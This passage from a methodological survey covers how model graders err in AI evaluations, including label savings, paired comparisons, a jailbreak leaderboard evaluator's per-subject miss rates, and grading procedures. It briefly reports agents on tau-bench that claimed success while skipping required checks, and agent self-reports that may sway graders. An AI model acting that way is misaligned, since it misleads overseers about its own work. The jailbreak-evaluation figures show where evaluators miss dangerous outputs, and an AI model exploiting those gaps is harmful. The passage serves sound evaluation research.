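A weak grader can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose evaluators use the grader's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions as the answer key, and 80 of those answers are correct. Model X gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model Y gets the same 80 right and 10 more. X shares the grader's other 15 mistakes, so it scores 95. Y shares only 10, so it scores 90, although it answered more questions correctly.

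Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Replacing the verdicts with the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer increased the saving somewhat, but it was still below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

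The theorem does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on label savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Choosing which outputs to label, instead of sampling them all at the same rate, can also reduce the number of labels needed, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests it rarely cut that number by more than half for frontier models.

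In 2026, Li extended the analysis to comparing two versions on the same tasks. Both versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so only the few on which they differ affect the comparison, and the grader helps less. For example, if a grader makes each label as informative as 1.5 labels when scoring one version, the two versions' results correlate at 0.6, and the grader's errors on them are unrelated, then each label is worth only 1.2 in the comparison. The grader helps more if it makes the same mistake on both versions, because the mistake cancels out in the difference between their scores. On SWE-bench, with 80 labelled tasks, using the grader narrowed the interval by just 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks.

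### Error rates by subject

A grader's errors can also vary with the subject, as the validation of *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) shows. The leaderboard used an automated evaluator to decide whether a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards) had produced usable help with a dangerous task. To validate the evaluator, five experts from the research organisation FAR.AI compared their labels on 10 shared examples, refined the instructions, and then labelled 600 responses, with one expert assigned to each. A second expert also labelled 20% of the sample, and agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.80.

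The evaluator disagreed with the experts on 84 responses. Reviewers relabelled those 84 without seeing either verdict and overturned 18 of the experts' labels. This left 66 disagreements and raised agreement from 86.0% to 89.0%.

The review could only raise agreement, because it covered only the disagreements. If reviewers had also checked the other 516 labels and overturned 18 of them (3.5%), agreement would not have risen. That is quite possible, since a kappa of 0.80 implies that two experts disagreed on roughly 10% of responses.

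| Subject | Successful jailbreaks missed | Failed jailbreaks counted as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 33.3% (20 of 60) | 0.0% (0 of 20) |
| Explosives | 26.9% (14 of 52) | 1.2% (1 of 85) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% (11 of 48) | 2.2% (2 of 91) |
| Chemical | 19.0% (8 of 42) | 7.6% (5 of 66) |
| Cyber | 11.4% (5 of 44) | 0.0% (0 of 92) |

The evaluator missed more successes than it falsely reported, so its raw rates are probably too low, especially in biology. With these error rates, a raw success rate of 60% would be corrected to 90% in biology but 68% in cyber. The biology figure is very uncertain because the true share of missed successes could be anywhere from 23% to 46%, which would put the corrected rate between 78% and the maximum of 100%.

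The labelled responses came from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Three of the four models in the main ranking are newer (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5), so applying these error rates to them would be the kind of reuse that failed in Li. The experts also found no successful jailbreaks of Opus 4.7 or, after the review, of GPT-5.5, so we can't use the labels to estimate how often the evaluator would miss one in either model.

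### Changing the procedure

Preventing errors can be better than estimating them, but some popular precautions have little measured effect. One is hiding an agent's closing message from the grader, which did not make the graders reliable in Advani's tests. Neither did asking them to check five specific criteria, go through the run step by step, or read only the user's requests and the tool outputs.

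Li randomised whether graders saw the agent's final message and found no detectable effect on how often they accepted failed work. There is also evidence that confident wording can sway graders, but it comes from different agents and tasks, so the findings are compatible. Hiding the message has no drawback and is still sensible when a self-report is not meant to count as evidence, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that it solves the problem.

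Checking the environment's final state is a bigger improvement, because it replaces the grader's impression with a record of what changed. But it can miss how the agent got there. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which 27% to 78% of the successes reported on tau-bench involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required check. An evaluator who cares whether the agent followed procedure also has to examine the log.

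Using graders from different model families removes some of the errors that the graders don't share, but the best number of graders varies. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found little benefit in using more than three. Li, Wang and colleagues used a program to choose graders for each item from a pool of ten. Agreement with people was highest with about five to eight graders and fell slightly with more. Larger panels had to include graders that the program predicted would be less reliable.

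The evaluator should settle the rubric before seeing the scores, to avoid choosing a definition that favours a particular model. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found that a good rubric can also make the choice of grader matter less. None of these studies measured the effect of settling the rubric early separately from the effect of having a good one. Li settled the whole plan before collecting the main verdicts, but recorded it in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm the date.

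Adjusting for a suspected bias can make scores worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested adjustments for length. In a set of summaries where length had a 0.79 correlation with human scores, the adjustment made it harder to identify the best summaries. In another set, with seven answers to each question, it reduced the share of top-two answers that were found from 58% to 52%. This second result is weaker evidence because the reference ranking came from GPT-4, which itself favours detailed answers. The adjustment helped when the human labels did not favour longer answers, so evaluators should check whether they do before adjusting for length.

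When no source is clearly best, the evaluator can report the results from all of them, as METR did with its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. If model A beats model B under every source, the ranking does not depend on which source is used. If the order changes, averaging the results would hide the disagreement. Several sources can share an error that makes all their results too high, so the range of results is not a confidence interval.

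### Wrong labels and unsettled definitions

All these corrections move the score towards the reference labels, so they also reproduce any mistakes in those labels. If the people labelling outputs accept 5 percentage points more than they should, prediction-powered inference gives an estimate that is 5 points too high, and more labels of the same kind would not fix the error. Using SWE-bench's tests to correct a grader would make the grader reject the sound patches that those tests reject.

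Reference labels can also come from another model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of the 54 code samples, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. As the paper acknowledges, its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth and assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. They suggest that where people consistently disagree, the target may have to be the distribution of human opinions instead of a single correct label.

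Correcting a biased score also requires deciding what the labels should measure. On tau-bench, Li compared two customer-service agents whose success rates differed by nine points according to the final database state. One model grader reversed their order because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignores. If the aim is to measure whether the agent leaves the database in the right state, the grader is wrong and a correction should restore the original order. But the grader may have detected something the database check cannot if the aim is to measure whether the agent follows good procedure, and correcting its scores to match the database would then remove that information. Collecting more labels cannot settle which aim is right, because labellers need to know the aim before they can judge the agents.
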